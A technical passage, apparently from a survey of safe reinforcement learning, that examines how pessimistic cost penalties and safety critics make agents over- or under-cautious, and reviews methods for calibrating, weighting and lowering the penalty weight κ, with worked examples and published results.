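As and colleagues compared two agents that collected data under the same kind of pessimistic cost limit. Their own agent first sought out states where its model was uncertain, while a greedy agent pursued only reward. On three robot-navigation tasks, their agent did much better and exceeded the cost limit only once. One would expect this result if pessimism keeps greedy agents from collecting the data that would correct it.

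But As and colleagues made the rewards sparse. In the button task, for example, the robot earned nothing until it was within 0.1 of the button. A greedy agent that has never reached that area has no reason to go in any particular direction, even with κ = 0. The comparison doesn't include a greedy agent without the penalty, so it can't separate the effect of pessimism from that of sparse reward.

In the fourth task, sparse reward seems sufficient to explain why the greedy agent failed to find a useful policy. The task was to swing up a pole on a cart, and agents earned reward only when the pole was upright and the cart near the centre. An agent that began by acting at random also failed, although its early exploration ignored the cost limit. Only the two agents that used uncertainty to guide their exploration succeeded.

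In another comparison on the cart task, the agent with restricted exploration even learned faster. The agent of As and colleagues succeeded after a million steps of exploration, while an agent that explored without any cost limit hadn't learned the dynamics well enough by then and needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to their agent having a smaller region to explore. The reward lay inside that region, and if it had lain outside, the restriction would have kept the agent away from it.

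The experiments strongly support rewarding an agent for exploring uncertain states when reward is sparse, but they are weak evidence that pessimism had trapped the greedy agents. A fairer test would use a dense reward and compare greedy agents with and without the penalty.

### The same effect in studies of learning

Researchers studying how people and organisations learn described this asymmetry long before researchers in safe reinforcement learning did. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. A learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly stops collecting data on options that gave poor results early on, so it may never discover that those results were bad luck. Denrell and March found that this biases learners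 against new and risky options.

The effect can occur without an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the cost of route B varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. After four runs, the average cost has a standard deviation of 1, so there is a 16% chance that it exceeds the limit of 3 even though the true mean is 2. An agent with κ = 0 that must pick one route would then reject B permanently. An unlucky start can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the penalty, but checking the log of rejected plans will show which one caused the rejection.

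*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Vuong and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem, which it calls pessimistic underexploration. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) to choose actions with a high predicted return, and a second network (the critic) makes the predictions. Many of these methods train two critics and use the lower prediction to avoid overestimating. If the lower prediction peaks at a poor action, the policy shifts towards that action and tries few others. The critics then get little data on the better actions, and the low estimates persist. The paper's method still trains the policy on the lower estimate but uses an optimistic one to choose exploratory actions.

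Their method learned faster on simulated robot tasks, which supports the idea that pessimism slows data collection. This isn't evidence that pessimism prevents learning permanently, because ordinary actor-critic methods often learn the same tasks eventually. They also studied pessimism about return rather than cost. A wrong optimistic guess about return only wastes time, while one about cost may cause an accident. More recent work, such as Li and colleagues' 2026 method, therefore combines optimistic exploration with a limit on cost.

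### A slow start or a permanent trap

An agent in a slow start is still collecting relevant data, but too slowly. Its penalties on the excluded options are falling, so it will eventually allow them. In a permanent trap, the penalties have stopped falling or are approaching a level that is still too high for the agent to allow those options.

A slow start can last long enough to look like a trap. If an option's true cost lies $m$ below the limit, the model predicts it correctly and its penalty is $\kappa/\sqrt n$, the option passes after

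$$n=\left(\frac{\kappa}{m}\right)^2$$

visits. For route B, with κ = 4 and $m=1$, that is 16. With κ = 40 it is 1,600, and an agent that reaches B by accident in 1% of runs would need about 160,000 runs. No training budget is likely to cover that, so the practical result is the same as a trap, but the remedy may be different. A small increase in exploration can end a slow start, while in a permanent trap more time under the same rules does nothing.

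Published runs are often too short to distinguish a permanent freeze from a temporary one. Ma and colleagues' running robot, with κ fixed at 10, was still frozen after 100 episodes, but it might have moved by 1,000. Its penalty also came from predicted noise, which may not fade with more data.

Plotting the penalty on a fixed set of rejected plans against the number of episodes is more informative than plotting return, which stays flat until a plan meets the cost limit and then jumps. The penalty keeps falling during a slow start, but in a trap it levels off while the plans' inflated cost (predicted cost plus penalty) is still above the limit. The plans have to stay the same because a planner that draws new candidates each time will mostly propose familiar ones.

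Some methods can stall for a long time but eventually recover. Hübotter and colleagues describe this for GoOSE, which picks a promising option and then tests safe ones nearby until it can decide whether the promising one is safe. If that option is far from the safe set, GoOSE may spend most of its tests investigating an option that turns out to be poor. It moves on once it has learned nearly everything it can from the safe set.

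### The added-data test

The most direct way to test whether missing data are making an agent too cautious is to add data from the region it avoids, refit the model and check whether the policy changes, while keeping κ, the cost limit and the planner the same. The data must come from a source other than the agent's normal operation, such as a human driver, another robot's logs or a simulator.

Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. One copy of the agent gets the same amount of extra data from familiar states, to check whether any additional training would have changed the policy. Another copy keeps training for a long time without added data. If it also changes its policy, the original agent was only learning slowly.

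| Result of adding the data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The inflated cost falls within the limit and the agent uses the region | Missing data were holding the agent back |
| The penalty falls, but the predicted cost rises above the limit | The agent was right to avoid the region |
| The penalty hardly falls | The uncertainty estimate includes noise or responds poorly to data |
| The inflated cost falls within the limit, but the policy stays the same | The region offers no better return, or another part of the agent is at fault |

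In the two-route example, 12 more runs on B lower its inflated cost to 3 and the agent switches to B, while 12 more runs on A don't change the agent's choice.

The amount of data needed can be roughly calculated for the warehouse robot from the earlier diagnosis. Its typical rejected plan had a predicted cost of 1.1 and a penalty of 1.7, against a limit of 2.0, so the penalty has to fall to 0.9. The robot had entered the unfamiliar aisle on three shifts. If the whole penalty comes from that aisle and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the robot needs data from about 11 shifts in total. An operator could drive it through the aisle on eight more shifts and then let it plan again. If it still avoided the aisle and the penalty had hardly changed, the operator could check the uncertainty estimate next.

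Whether new data corrects the pessimism depends partly on its source. A careful human driver may cross the aisle slowly and never visit the states the robot would pass through at full speed, which leaves the penalty on the robot's own plans high. Simulated data will lower the penalty even if the simulator is wrong about the aisle, so a change of policy then shows that the agent responds to data, but not that the new policy is safe.

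None of the experiments described above by Moldovan and Abbeel, Hübotter and colleagues, or As and colleagues includes this test with both comparisons. The closest is the gridworld in which the explorer accepted the south-eastern move after seeing more of the map. New data changed the decision while the safety level stayed the same, but the explorer had collected that data itself, so it was never trapped. Wendl and colleagues' race car experiment is also inconclusive, because the car's bonus for visiting uncertain states may have kept it out of the trap.

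Ma and colleagues' gridworld would suit the test well. Its penalty depends only on visit counts, so a researcher could sample extra transitions for chosen state-action pairs without changing anything else. The researcher could then compare the new policy with the exact optimum to measure how much of the lost return the added data recovered.

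## Choosing how strong the penalty is and where it applies

Learned safety critics tend to underestimate cost, and part of the penalty only offsets that error. Lowering κ can help when pessimism keeps an agent away from useful data, but a designer who lowers it without checking for underestimation may get an agent that breaks the cost limit.

### Why critics underestimate cost

The optimizer's curse makes a planner's chosen plan look too cheap, and it also affects a safety critic while it learns. When an agent exceeds its limit, training moves the policy towards actions with a low predicted cost, and many of those are actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. If $\epsilon_a$ is the critic's error on action $a$, with an average of zero, then

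$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big]\le\min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the ten estimates is 0.69 on average. The critic learns each state's cost partly from its own prediction for the next state, so the underestimate spreads back to earlier states.

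Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured cost underestimation in CPO and PID-Lagrangian. They ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had made the same comparison for SAC-Lag, using 100 episodes. SAC-Lag is an off-policy agent, meaning it also learns from data collected by its earlier policies. It severely underestimated cost on two tasks and kept to the limit poorly. Wu, Tang and colleagues argue that old data make the problem worse, because the critic must predict the cost of a policy that behaves differently from the ones that produced the data. Li and colleagues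 likewise attribute violations in off-policy agents to underestimated cost and to exploration that ignores cost.

The cost estimates were too low in all three agents, which is good evidence that underestimation is common. It's less clear how many violations this causes, since an oscillating multiplier causes violations too.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train several safety critics and use their mean prediction plus κ times their standard deviation. This is part of CAL, which Li and colleagues later compared with their own method. When Wu and colleagues set κ to 0, violations rose sharply, and on two button tasks the agent never settled within the limit. Raising κ generally lowered cost, but setting it too high limited reward.

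The comparison by As and colleagues on the pendulum and cart tasks, mentioned earlier, is a cleaner test of pessimism because the version without pessimism differed from the full agent only in using the model's average prediction to check plans. Over ten episodes of exploration, only that version incurred costs. This is strong evidence that pessimism kept the full agent from incurring them, though only on two small tasks with Gaussian process models.

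### Harm that cannot be undone

An average cost may not distinguish many small accidents from a rare catastrophic one. If a scratch costs 1 and wrecking the robot costs 100, a policy that scratches the robot on every run has the same expected cost as one that wrecks it once in 100 runs. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run and is too damaged to try again.

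Suppose a bold policy earns 10 per run with a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, and a cautious policy earns 6 with a 0.1% chance. The bold policy is better on any single run, but it lasts 100 runs on average and earns about 1,000 in total, while the cautious policy lasts 1,000 runs and earns about 6,000. Total return is also the wrong measure if the possible harm is an injury to a person.

A wrecked robot collects no more data, which is a reason to accept a larger κ than the average costs alone would justify. It is also a reason not to rely on the agent's own experience. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns about failure only from a yes-or-no signal has to fail a few times. When the harm is irreversible, those failures should happen in a simulator or come from existing logs.

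### A starting value for κ

A designer can take κ from a safety proof or search for it. The proofs discussed earlier give values so large that most agents would be unable to act, partly because the proofs use loose bounds. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter pessimistic cost estimates that still guarantee no violation in any episode. The result covers problems with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't provide a κ for a neural network.

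The range of κ to search depends on what κ multiplies. In Wu and colleagues' method, it multiplies the standard deviation of predicted long-run cost, which is already in units of cost. If the critics' errors were normally distributed and this standard deviation matched their actual spread, the penalized estimate would be at least as high as the true cost 69% of the time with κ = 0.5, 84% with κ = 1 and 98% with κ = 2. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 2, and a similar range is a sensible start for other tasks.

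Other methods multiply κ by the disagreement between predictions of the next state, which may be measured in metres or radians. *SPiDR* (2025) describes one such method for robots that train in simulation before working in the real world. The robot trains in many randomly varied simulators, a practice called domain randomisation. The method predicts the next state with several of these simulators and adds to the cost a penalty that depends on how much the predictions differ. Here κ has to convert a distance between states into a cost, so a good value for one robot is little help in choosing a value for another.

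If the simulators disagree by 0.02 metres per step on a familiar 30-step route, the total disagreement is 0.6. With a cost limit of 0.5, κ = 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.06, or 12% of the limit, while κ = 1 adds 0.6 and rules out the route. A search could start at 0.1, but on a real robot it is safer to start with a high κ and lower it, because a κ that is too high usually only reduces return.

The range of simulated conditions acts as a second penalty weight. Doubling the range of friction would roughly double the disagreement about sliding, which has the same effect as doubling κ. More training in the same simulators doesn't reduce this disagreement. If all the simulators share a wrong assumption, their predictions may be close to each other but wrong.

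Before raising κ to stop violations, it's worth checking whether the multiplier is oscillating. CAL adds a term to the multiplier based on the current gap between the pessimistic cost and the limit. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues' agent with this term and κ = 0.5 had far fewer violations than agents without it that used a much larger κ.

### Checking and correcting the uncertainty

A value of κ means little unless the uncertainty it multiplies is calibrated. Bethell and colleagues found that error rises with stated uncertainty. This is evidence that their uncertainties are ranked correctly, but it does not show that their sizes are right.

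Checking the size takes a set of test states with known expected costs. A single run isn't enough, because its cost also depends on chance. If the cost per run has a standard deviation of 2, an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.2, and an average over 1,000 runs has one of 0.06. For each test state, the designer then computes

$$z=\frac{\text{measured cost}-\text{predicted cost}}{u}.$$

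The inflated estimate covers the measured cost if $z\le\kappa$. The last column below comes from an invented test.

| κ | Coverage if errors are normal and $u$ has the right size | Coverage in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 77% |
| 3.8 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

In this test, the critic underestimates cost by $0.5u$ on average, and its errors spread twice as widely as $u$ implies. The designer could get 95% coverage by setting κ to 3.8. Recalibrating the critic, by adding $0.5u$ to each predicted cost and doubling $u$, gives the same penalty with κ = 1.64, the standard value for 95% coverage when errors are normal. The designer can then keep κ at 1.64 whenever the critic is retrained and recalibrated.

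A single value of κ may not suit every state. If familiar states need a κ of 1.2 for 95% coverage and unfamiliar ones need 5, a value of 3.8 penalises familiar states about three times as much as necessary and still leaves unfamiliar ones below 95% coverage. The designer should therefore check coverage separately for low and high uncertainty. For neural networks, As and colleagues point to a 2018 method by Kuleshov and colleagues, which uses held-out data to learn how often predictions at each stated confidence level are right and adjusts the levels to match.

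The model's predictions are hardest to check in the states the agent avoids. A designer can simulate an unfamiliar area by removing all data from a well-known one, refitting the model and testing its predictions there. For the warehouse robot, this could be an aisle it uses every day. The result is only a rough guide to the model's accuracy in an aisle the robot has never used, which may differ in important ways.

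The test should also include plans the agent chose. Because of the optimizer's curse, coverage on those plans may be well below 95% even if coverage on random states is exactly 95%. The safety proofs also assume coverage everywhere at once, which good average coverage doesn't guarantee. If errors are independent and coverage is 95% at each step, all 30 predictions in a plan would be covered only 21% of the time.

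Ensemble disagreement may also be too low early in training. On one of Wu and colleagues' button tasks, the pessimistic estimate did not exceed the true cost at first, which they attribute to how rarely cost occurred. Critics trained on very few collisions may all predict a low cost, so their disagreement is close to zero. Raising κ then has little effect, because κ multiplies that disagreement. Adding critics to the ensemble generally lowered cost, but the reduction was clear mainly on the harder CarButton2 task.

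### A penalty near known accidents

The same amount of pessimism can help or harm depending on where it applies. Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them:

$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance from $s$ to each of its ten nearest stored states, measured after compressing the states, and ξ is 0.001. A stored state adds 1 to the sum at zero distance, about 0.5 at a distance of 0.03 and 0.09 at 0.1, so the extra cost stays close to known accidents. MICE then scales it by a weight that rises when the critic underestimates measured cost and falls when it overestimates.

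In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the critic's error approached zero with MICE, and MICE led to fewer violations than the other methods they tested, at a similar return. When they replaced MICE's extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 added to every estimate, return fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. This is good evidence that MICE doesn't work merely by raising every estimate, and it fits the earlier point that adding a constant leaves the critic's slopes unchanged.

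MICE penalises only known dangers, so it doesn't discourage the agent from entering unfamiliar safe areas, but it also doesn't penalise new kinds of hazard. The agent needs accidents to fill its memory. Where accidents would be too damaging, as in driving, Gao and colleagues suggest using existing datasets.

### A penalty on departures from the data

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic raises cost estimates much more broadly. Training minimises

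$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where π is the current policy, $D$ the stored data and $y$ the usual training target, which is the observed cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The first two terms are the push described earlier, up for the policy's actions and down for recorded ones, and the third keeps predictions close to the target. The weight α sets how strong the inflation is.

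For a critic that stores a separate number for each action, setting the slope to zero gives the result of one update:

$$Q_C(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $D(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the stored data in that state. If the policy takes an action 60% of the time and the data contain it 10% of the time, its estimate rises by 5α. If the percentages are the other way round, the estimate falls by 0.83α.

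The formula contains only shares, so an action with 10 records out of 100 gets the same increase in estimated cost as one with 100,000 out of a million. More data therefore reduces this increase only if it brings the data's mix of actions closer to the policy's. This differs from a penalty on epistemic uncertainty, and an agent with this critic can stay over-conservative even about actions with many records.

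Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update, and greater overestimation lowers the bound. But the bound also contains the term

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ limits how far the policy may change in one update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. A bound on a probability is useful only below 1, so the theorem is little help in choosing α.

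### Weighting the penalty by uncertainty and cost

Bethell and colleagues try to limit the inflation to places where the critic is uncertain or predicts a high cost. For each recorded state and action, they estimate uncertainty as

$$u=g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ lists how much the prediction would change if each of the critic's weights changed slightly, the sum covers a batch of 64 samples, and δ (here a different constant, 0.000001) keeps the calculation stable. If many samples in the batch affect the same weights in the same way, $u$ is low. A sample unlike the rest has a high $u$.

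They then turn this into a weight,

$$\tilde u=\log(1+u)\times\begin{cases}2&\text{if the predicted cost is above the batch average}\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A sample with $u=0.1$ and a low predicted cost gets a weight of 0.10. One with $u=0.9$ and a high predicted cost gets 1.28, about 13 times as much.

Anyone who reuses the formula should check how much $u$ varies. When calculated exactly, $u$ can't exceed 1 for a sample in the batch. The critic has over 65,000 parameters and the batch only 64 samples, so $u$ would be close to 1 for nearly every sample unless the batch contained near-duplicates. The weight would then depend almost entirely on predicted cost. Bethell and colleagues' plots show a range of uncertainties, so their code may use an approximation.

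The weight $\tilde u$ multiplies an extra term in the critic's training. With $q$ for the predicted cost after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, the term is

$$\tfrac12\,\tilde u(s,a)\Big[q(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}e^{q(s,a')}\Big],$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and the $a'$ are random alternatives. Minimising it lowers the estimate for the recorded action and raises the estimates for the alternatives, mostly those that already look costly. If two alternatives have $q=0$ and $q=2$, the more costly one gets 88% of the push.

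The published formula reverses the two parts in the brackets, which would lower the alternatives' costs instead of raising them. The version here matches Bethell and colleagues' description and Bharadhwaj and colleagues' formula, but it's worth checking the sign in the code.

The weight also depends only on the recorded action. Suppose a robot has driven straight through a doorway thousands of times but has never turned left there. The uncertainty about driving straight is low, so the cost estimate for turning left is inflated only slightly, even though the cost of that turn is unknown.

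Bethell and colleagues prove that random alternatives produce a stronger penalty than alternatives drawn from the policy, provided the policy chooses risky actions less often than chance. But the proof's bound is weakened by the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so with 64 of them the guarantee applies only if the predicted cost of risky actions is more than 4.2 standard deviations above the lowest possible prediction. The experiments therefore support the choice of random alternatives more than the theorem does.

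Those experiments support the claim that the method gives more accurate cost slopes, but its agents still exceeded the stated limit on several tasks in deployment. Training also took up to twice as long, for example 20 hours instead of 10 on CarGoal2.

### Filling gaps with interpolated costs

After each update, Bethell and colleagues' method picks the most uncertain samples in the batch and gives each a new target cost, an average over its nearest neighbours:

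$$c_u=\sum_k w_k c_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{1/d_k}{\sum_j 1/d_j}.$$

Here $c_k$ is a neighbour's cost and $d_k$ is its distance, so closer neighbours get more weight. The critic then moves its prediction towards $c_u$ to stop poorly sampled areas from keeping an inflated cost permanently.

This step gathers no new evidence. It assumes that cost changes smoothly between neighbouring samples, which is wrong at the edge of a hazard. Suppose a car has driven safely on both sides of a thin post and hit it once. The collision is unlike the samples around it, so the method may select it as uncertain. All its neighbours have zero cost, so its new target is also zero, which lowers the critic's cost estimate for the only recorded collision. The ordinary training target raises the estimate again whenever the collision appears in a batch, but this correction is unavailable for a post the car has never hit.

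From the notation, $c_k$ appears to be the cost of a single step, whereas the safety critic predicts long-run cost. If it is, interpolation could also weaken the critic's advance warning of a collision. With Bethell and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, a state ten steps before a collision with a cost of 1 should have an estimate of 0.60, but its neighbours have no immediate cost, so interpolation would pull the estimate towards zero.

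As a safeguard, the method uses a trust region, which penalises updates that change the critic's predictions by more than a set amount. Bethell and colleagues argue that this prevents a wrong interpolated cost from distorting the critic. But the trust region limits the change from each update, not the total change, and the method makes one update per step, or up to 1,000 in an episode. If each update lowered an estimate by 0.001, together they could reduce a predicted cost of 1 to zero within one episode, unless ordinary training restored it.

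They also trained a version without the interpolation step. The table gives average costs without and with it, and the reward in deployment.

| Task (cost limit) | Training cost: without, with | Deployment cost: without, with | Deployment reward: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 1.06, 0.96 | 2.60, 0.70 | 5.79, 7.19 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 5.53, 5.05 | 26.30, 20.30 | 9.38, 9.48 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 6.37, 6.02 | 22.20, 15.90 | 7.65, 6.41 |
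| CarButton2 (5.0) | 8.02, 6.32 | 24.00, 13.60 | 9.59, 8.51 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | 3.34, 3.20 | 2.97, 2.45 | 4.78, 4.78 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 0.62, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20 | 5.74, 5.44 |

The step lowered the average cost on all six tasks, both in training and in deployment. If the step had no effect, the average cost in training would fall on all six tasks about one time in 64. But the differences on individual tasks are uncertain. On CarButton2, for example, the deployment costs are 24.00 ± 41.23 without the step and 13.60 ± 13.71 with it.

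These results are moderate evidence that interpolation doesn't make agents more dangerous on this kind of task, but weaker evidence that it reduces over-conservatism. An agent that is no longer needlessly cautious should earn more reward. With interpolation, however, the deployed agent earned less on both button tasks, and reward during training on HalfCheetah fell from 6.64 to 3.76. FetchReach fits the claim better, since reward during training rose from 0.55 to 3.92.

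None of the six tasks isolates a thin hazard between well-sampled safe areas. A designer could build such a task in a simulator and compare the predicted cost at the hazard with and without interpolation. The designer could also easily exclude from interpolation every sample with a recorded cost above zero, so that the critic never averages away an accident the agent has already had.

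## Lowering the penalty during training

A penalty that suits an agent's first episodes is often too strong later, when its model predicts cost better. The penalty can shrink because the uncertainty $u$ falls with new data, or because a schedule or a feedback rule lowers κ.

| What lowers the penalty | Information it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New data, with κ fixed | The model's uncertainty about each state and action | Uncertainty stays high wherever the agent never goes |
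| A schedule for κ (annealing) | The number of episodes so far | κ falls whether or not the model has improved |
| Feedback from measured cost | The cost of the agent's recent behaviour | That cost says little about behaviour the agent hasn't tried |

### Waiting for the uncertainty to fall

Wendl and colleagues derive κ from their theory and keep it fixed, so only the uncertainty changes. This is the easiest approach to justify, because the penalty falls only where the model has become more certain. It fails when the agent is caught in the trap described earlier and never visits the states it is uncertain about. The penalty can also fall too far if all the networks in an ensemble come to share the same error.

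CAL, the method in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tries to bring in useful data sooner. It keeps κ fixed and uses an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the multiplier λ in the policy update with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-b\,(C-\tilde J_c)\big),$$

where $\tilde J_c$ is the pessimistic cost and $b$ a positive constant. Suppose λ is 3, $b$ is 0.5 and the limit is 10. At a pessimistic cost of 14, the effective weight is 5, which pulls the policy back quickly. At a pessimistic cost of 6 the weight is only 1, although λ itself may take many updates to come down. The policy therefore stays close to the pessimistic limit and doesn't retreat far below it. The agent collects its data there, the critics' disagreement about that region shrinks, and the boundary of the safe set moves outwards.

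Wu and colleagues tracked this on two tasks with κ at 0.5, and found that the critics' disagreement fell towards zero and the pessimistic estimate approached the true cost. This is good evidence that the boundary moved outwards for a sound reason, but weaker evidence that the augmented Lagrangian caused the move, because disagreement usually falls as any agent collects data. Their proof of stability also applies only near a locally optimal policy. The method can widen the safe set at its edge, but it doesn't particularly help with a separate route that the agent never takes.

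### Annealing on a schedule

A designer could halve κ every ten episodes. This takes one line of code, and it may work if earlier runs have shown how fast the model improves. But κ keeps falling even after a violation, or if the agent has spent every episode standing still.

Annealing κ also counts the same data twice, because $u$ already shrinks as data accumulates. If the model's error and $u$ both shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, a fixed κ keeps the penalty in proportion to the error. If κ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ too, going from 4 runs to 400 cuts the error tenfold but the penalty a hundredfold. With calibrated, normally distributed errors and κ falling from 2 to 0.2, the share of true costs at or below the inflated estimate drops from 98% to 58%.

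The safety proofs don't support annealing either. Ma and colleagues would need a $u$ about 16% larger to cover all 30 rounds of their gridworld experiment at once than to cover a single round.

A schedule can instead apply to the cost limit. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues start with a strict limit and gradually loosen it to the real one. They also include the remaining cost budget in the agent's state, so it can act more carefully when little is left. On six robot tasks, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and compared the result with PID-Lagrangian.

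With the schedule, the average cost per step over training was 22% to 30% lower. Most of this reduction follows directly from the stricter limits. If each limit lasts equally long, the average limit is 17.5 per episode, and on five of the six tasks the agents' costs come to about 18 per 1,000 steps. More usefully, the strict start did little damage to the final return, which was lower on four tasks and higher on two, with the largest drop being 13% on CarGoal1. But each limit lasted about 10.6 million steps, so the agent needed almost 32 million to reach the last one.

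Starting with a low cost limit and raising it during training reduces early accidents but doesn't fix over-conservatism. In the two-route example, route B has an inflated cost of 4 at κ = 4, so it stays excluded even when the limit rises from 1.5 to its real value of 3, unless data from permitted behaviour lower B's penalty in the meantime.

Sootla and colleagues also use measured cost to adjust the schedule. One version adds a term for the current gap between limit and cost to a running sum of past gaps, and another learns by trial and error when to move between limits. Both reduced violations on a pendulum task, but neither prevented an initial burst of violations, which the researchers see no way to avoid without further assumptions about the environment.

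### The feedback rule

Ma and colleagues lower κ when the agent's measured cost is below the limit and raise it when the cost is above:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\kappa_t+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_t)-C)\big).$$

Here $t$ counts episodes, $J_c(\pi_t)$ is the measured cost and α sets how fast κ changes. They call this a PI controller, which responds to both the current error and the sum of past errors. But the rule as written makes κ only a running sum, so κ can lag and overshoot as a Lagrange multiplier can.

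In the two-route example, κ starts at 4, the limit is 3 and the agent always takes route A at a cost of 1. With α = 0.1, each episode changes κ by 0.1 × (1 − 3) = −0.2. Route B has a predicted cost of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, so it meets the limit once κ falls to 2, after 10 episodes.

| Episodes completed | κ | Inflated cost of B | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.00 | A |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.50 | A |
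| 10 | 2.0 | 3.00 | B |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.27 | B |
| 30 | 0.0 | 2.00 | B |

In general, the escape time is

$$N=\frac{\kappa_0-\kappa_B}{\alpha\,(C-c_A)},\qquad \kappa_B=\frac{C-\hat c_B}{u_B},$$

where $\kappa_B$ is the largest weight at which B passes. The agent needs slack on its familiar route. If A cost 2.9, the escape would take 200 episodes, and if A cost 3, κ would never fall.

The last row of the table shows a drawback. B's true cost is 2, so κ keeps falling after the agent has found the best route, and by episode 30 the penalty is gone. If a new route then appears, the agent will judge it by its raw predicted cost, with no protection from the optimizer's curse. The same happens whenever the best policy's true cost is below the limit.

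The size of each change in κ also depends on the optimiser. Ma and colleagues list Adam, which rescales its steps, in their settings for updating κ. Under the plain rule with α = 0.1, one running-robot episode with a cost of 100, against the limit of 152, would call for a decrease of 5.2, enough to take κ from its starting value of 1 to zero. At the same learning rate, Adam moves κ by roughly 0.1 per episode when the gap between cost and limit is steady.

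But Adam also averages recent gaps, which can delay the response to a violation. Suppose many episodes in a row each have a cost of 144, which is 8 below the limit. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, κ rises after the next episode only if that episode's cost is more than 72 over the limit.

OmniSafe (2023) includes its own version of the method, which updates κ from the average episode cost. It logs κ as a Lagrange multiplier, which is misleading because the planner multiplies κ by the uncertainty and adds the result to the predicted cost. The planner also scales each plan's cost up to a 1,000-step episode before comparing it with the limit, so a penalty of 0.01 per step adds 10 to the total.

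### A limit of zero

When $C=0$, the rule can never lower κ, because measured cost is never negative. κ stays the same after an episode with zero cost and rises after any other.

Under the published rule, κ could only rise on Ma and colleagues' racing task, because the limit is zero and their appendix describes no exception for it. Adam doesn't change this, because an average of gaps that are all zero or positive can't be negative. κ starts at 0.1, instead of 1 as in the running task, and with a learning rate of 0.01 it could reach roughly 2 at most over 200 episodes. The agent's final return of 21.7 lies between those for fixed weights of 0.1 and 1, which is consistent with a slow rise from a low start. The racing result is therefore evidence for starting with little pessimism and adding more, but it doesn't show whether relaxing a penalty that is too strong would help.

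The appendix also gives the formula for the inflated skid prediction without κ. If that formula were correct, κ would have no effect on this task, but the fixed weights gave very different results, so the formula probably omits κ by mistake.

A designer whose limit is zero can keep that limit in the planner and use a small tolerance in the feedback rule. With a tolerance of 0.05 skids per episode, an episode with one skid raises κ by 0.95α and an episode without a skid lowers it by 0.05α, so 19 episodes without a skid cancel one skid. The designer then has to accept about one skid in 20 episodes.

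### How well the feedback rule has worked

In the 100 gridworlds, Ma and colleagues' adaptive agent had no violations and a near-optimal average return of 0.494. Its average cost was 0.098, just under the limit of 0.1. The penalty weight κ oscillated but mostly fell during training. It took very different values in different worlds, which supports their argument that no single weight suits every world.

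The count of zero violations probably leaves out the first round, when some policies seem to have broken the limit. Ma and colleagues take the result as support for their safety theorems, but the theorems apply to a fixed and much larger penalty.

The gridworlds favoured feedback in two ways. The rule appears to have received the exact expected cost of each policy, whereas a real agent must estimate it from noisy episodes. Each episode also began in a random square, so the agent saw the whole grid whatever its policy. An agent that always starts from the same place could miss whole regions.

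On the running task, the adaptive agent reached a return of 1,456 at a cost of 144 and violated the constraint in an average of 1.7 of every 100 episodes. An agent with a fixed penalty weight of 1 had no violations, but its return was a quarter lower. This is good evidence that feedback can recover return with only a small loss of safety on a task where danger increases gradually. Cost on this task is speed, so a run at 144 is informative about a run at 150, whereas a collision gives no such warning.

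### Familiar behaviour is poor evidence

The agent drove only route A during the ten episodes that lowered κ enough to allow route B, so κ would have fallen by the same amount if B's true cost had been 8 or 800. Lowering κ also reduces the penalty most where the agent has least data. When κ falls from 4 to 2, the penalty falls by 0.1 on a familiar route with $u=0.05$ and by 1 on B. An agent that stands still at zero cost lowers κ by 0.3 per episode, faster than one on route A, but learns nothing about driving.

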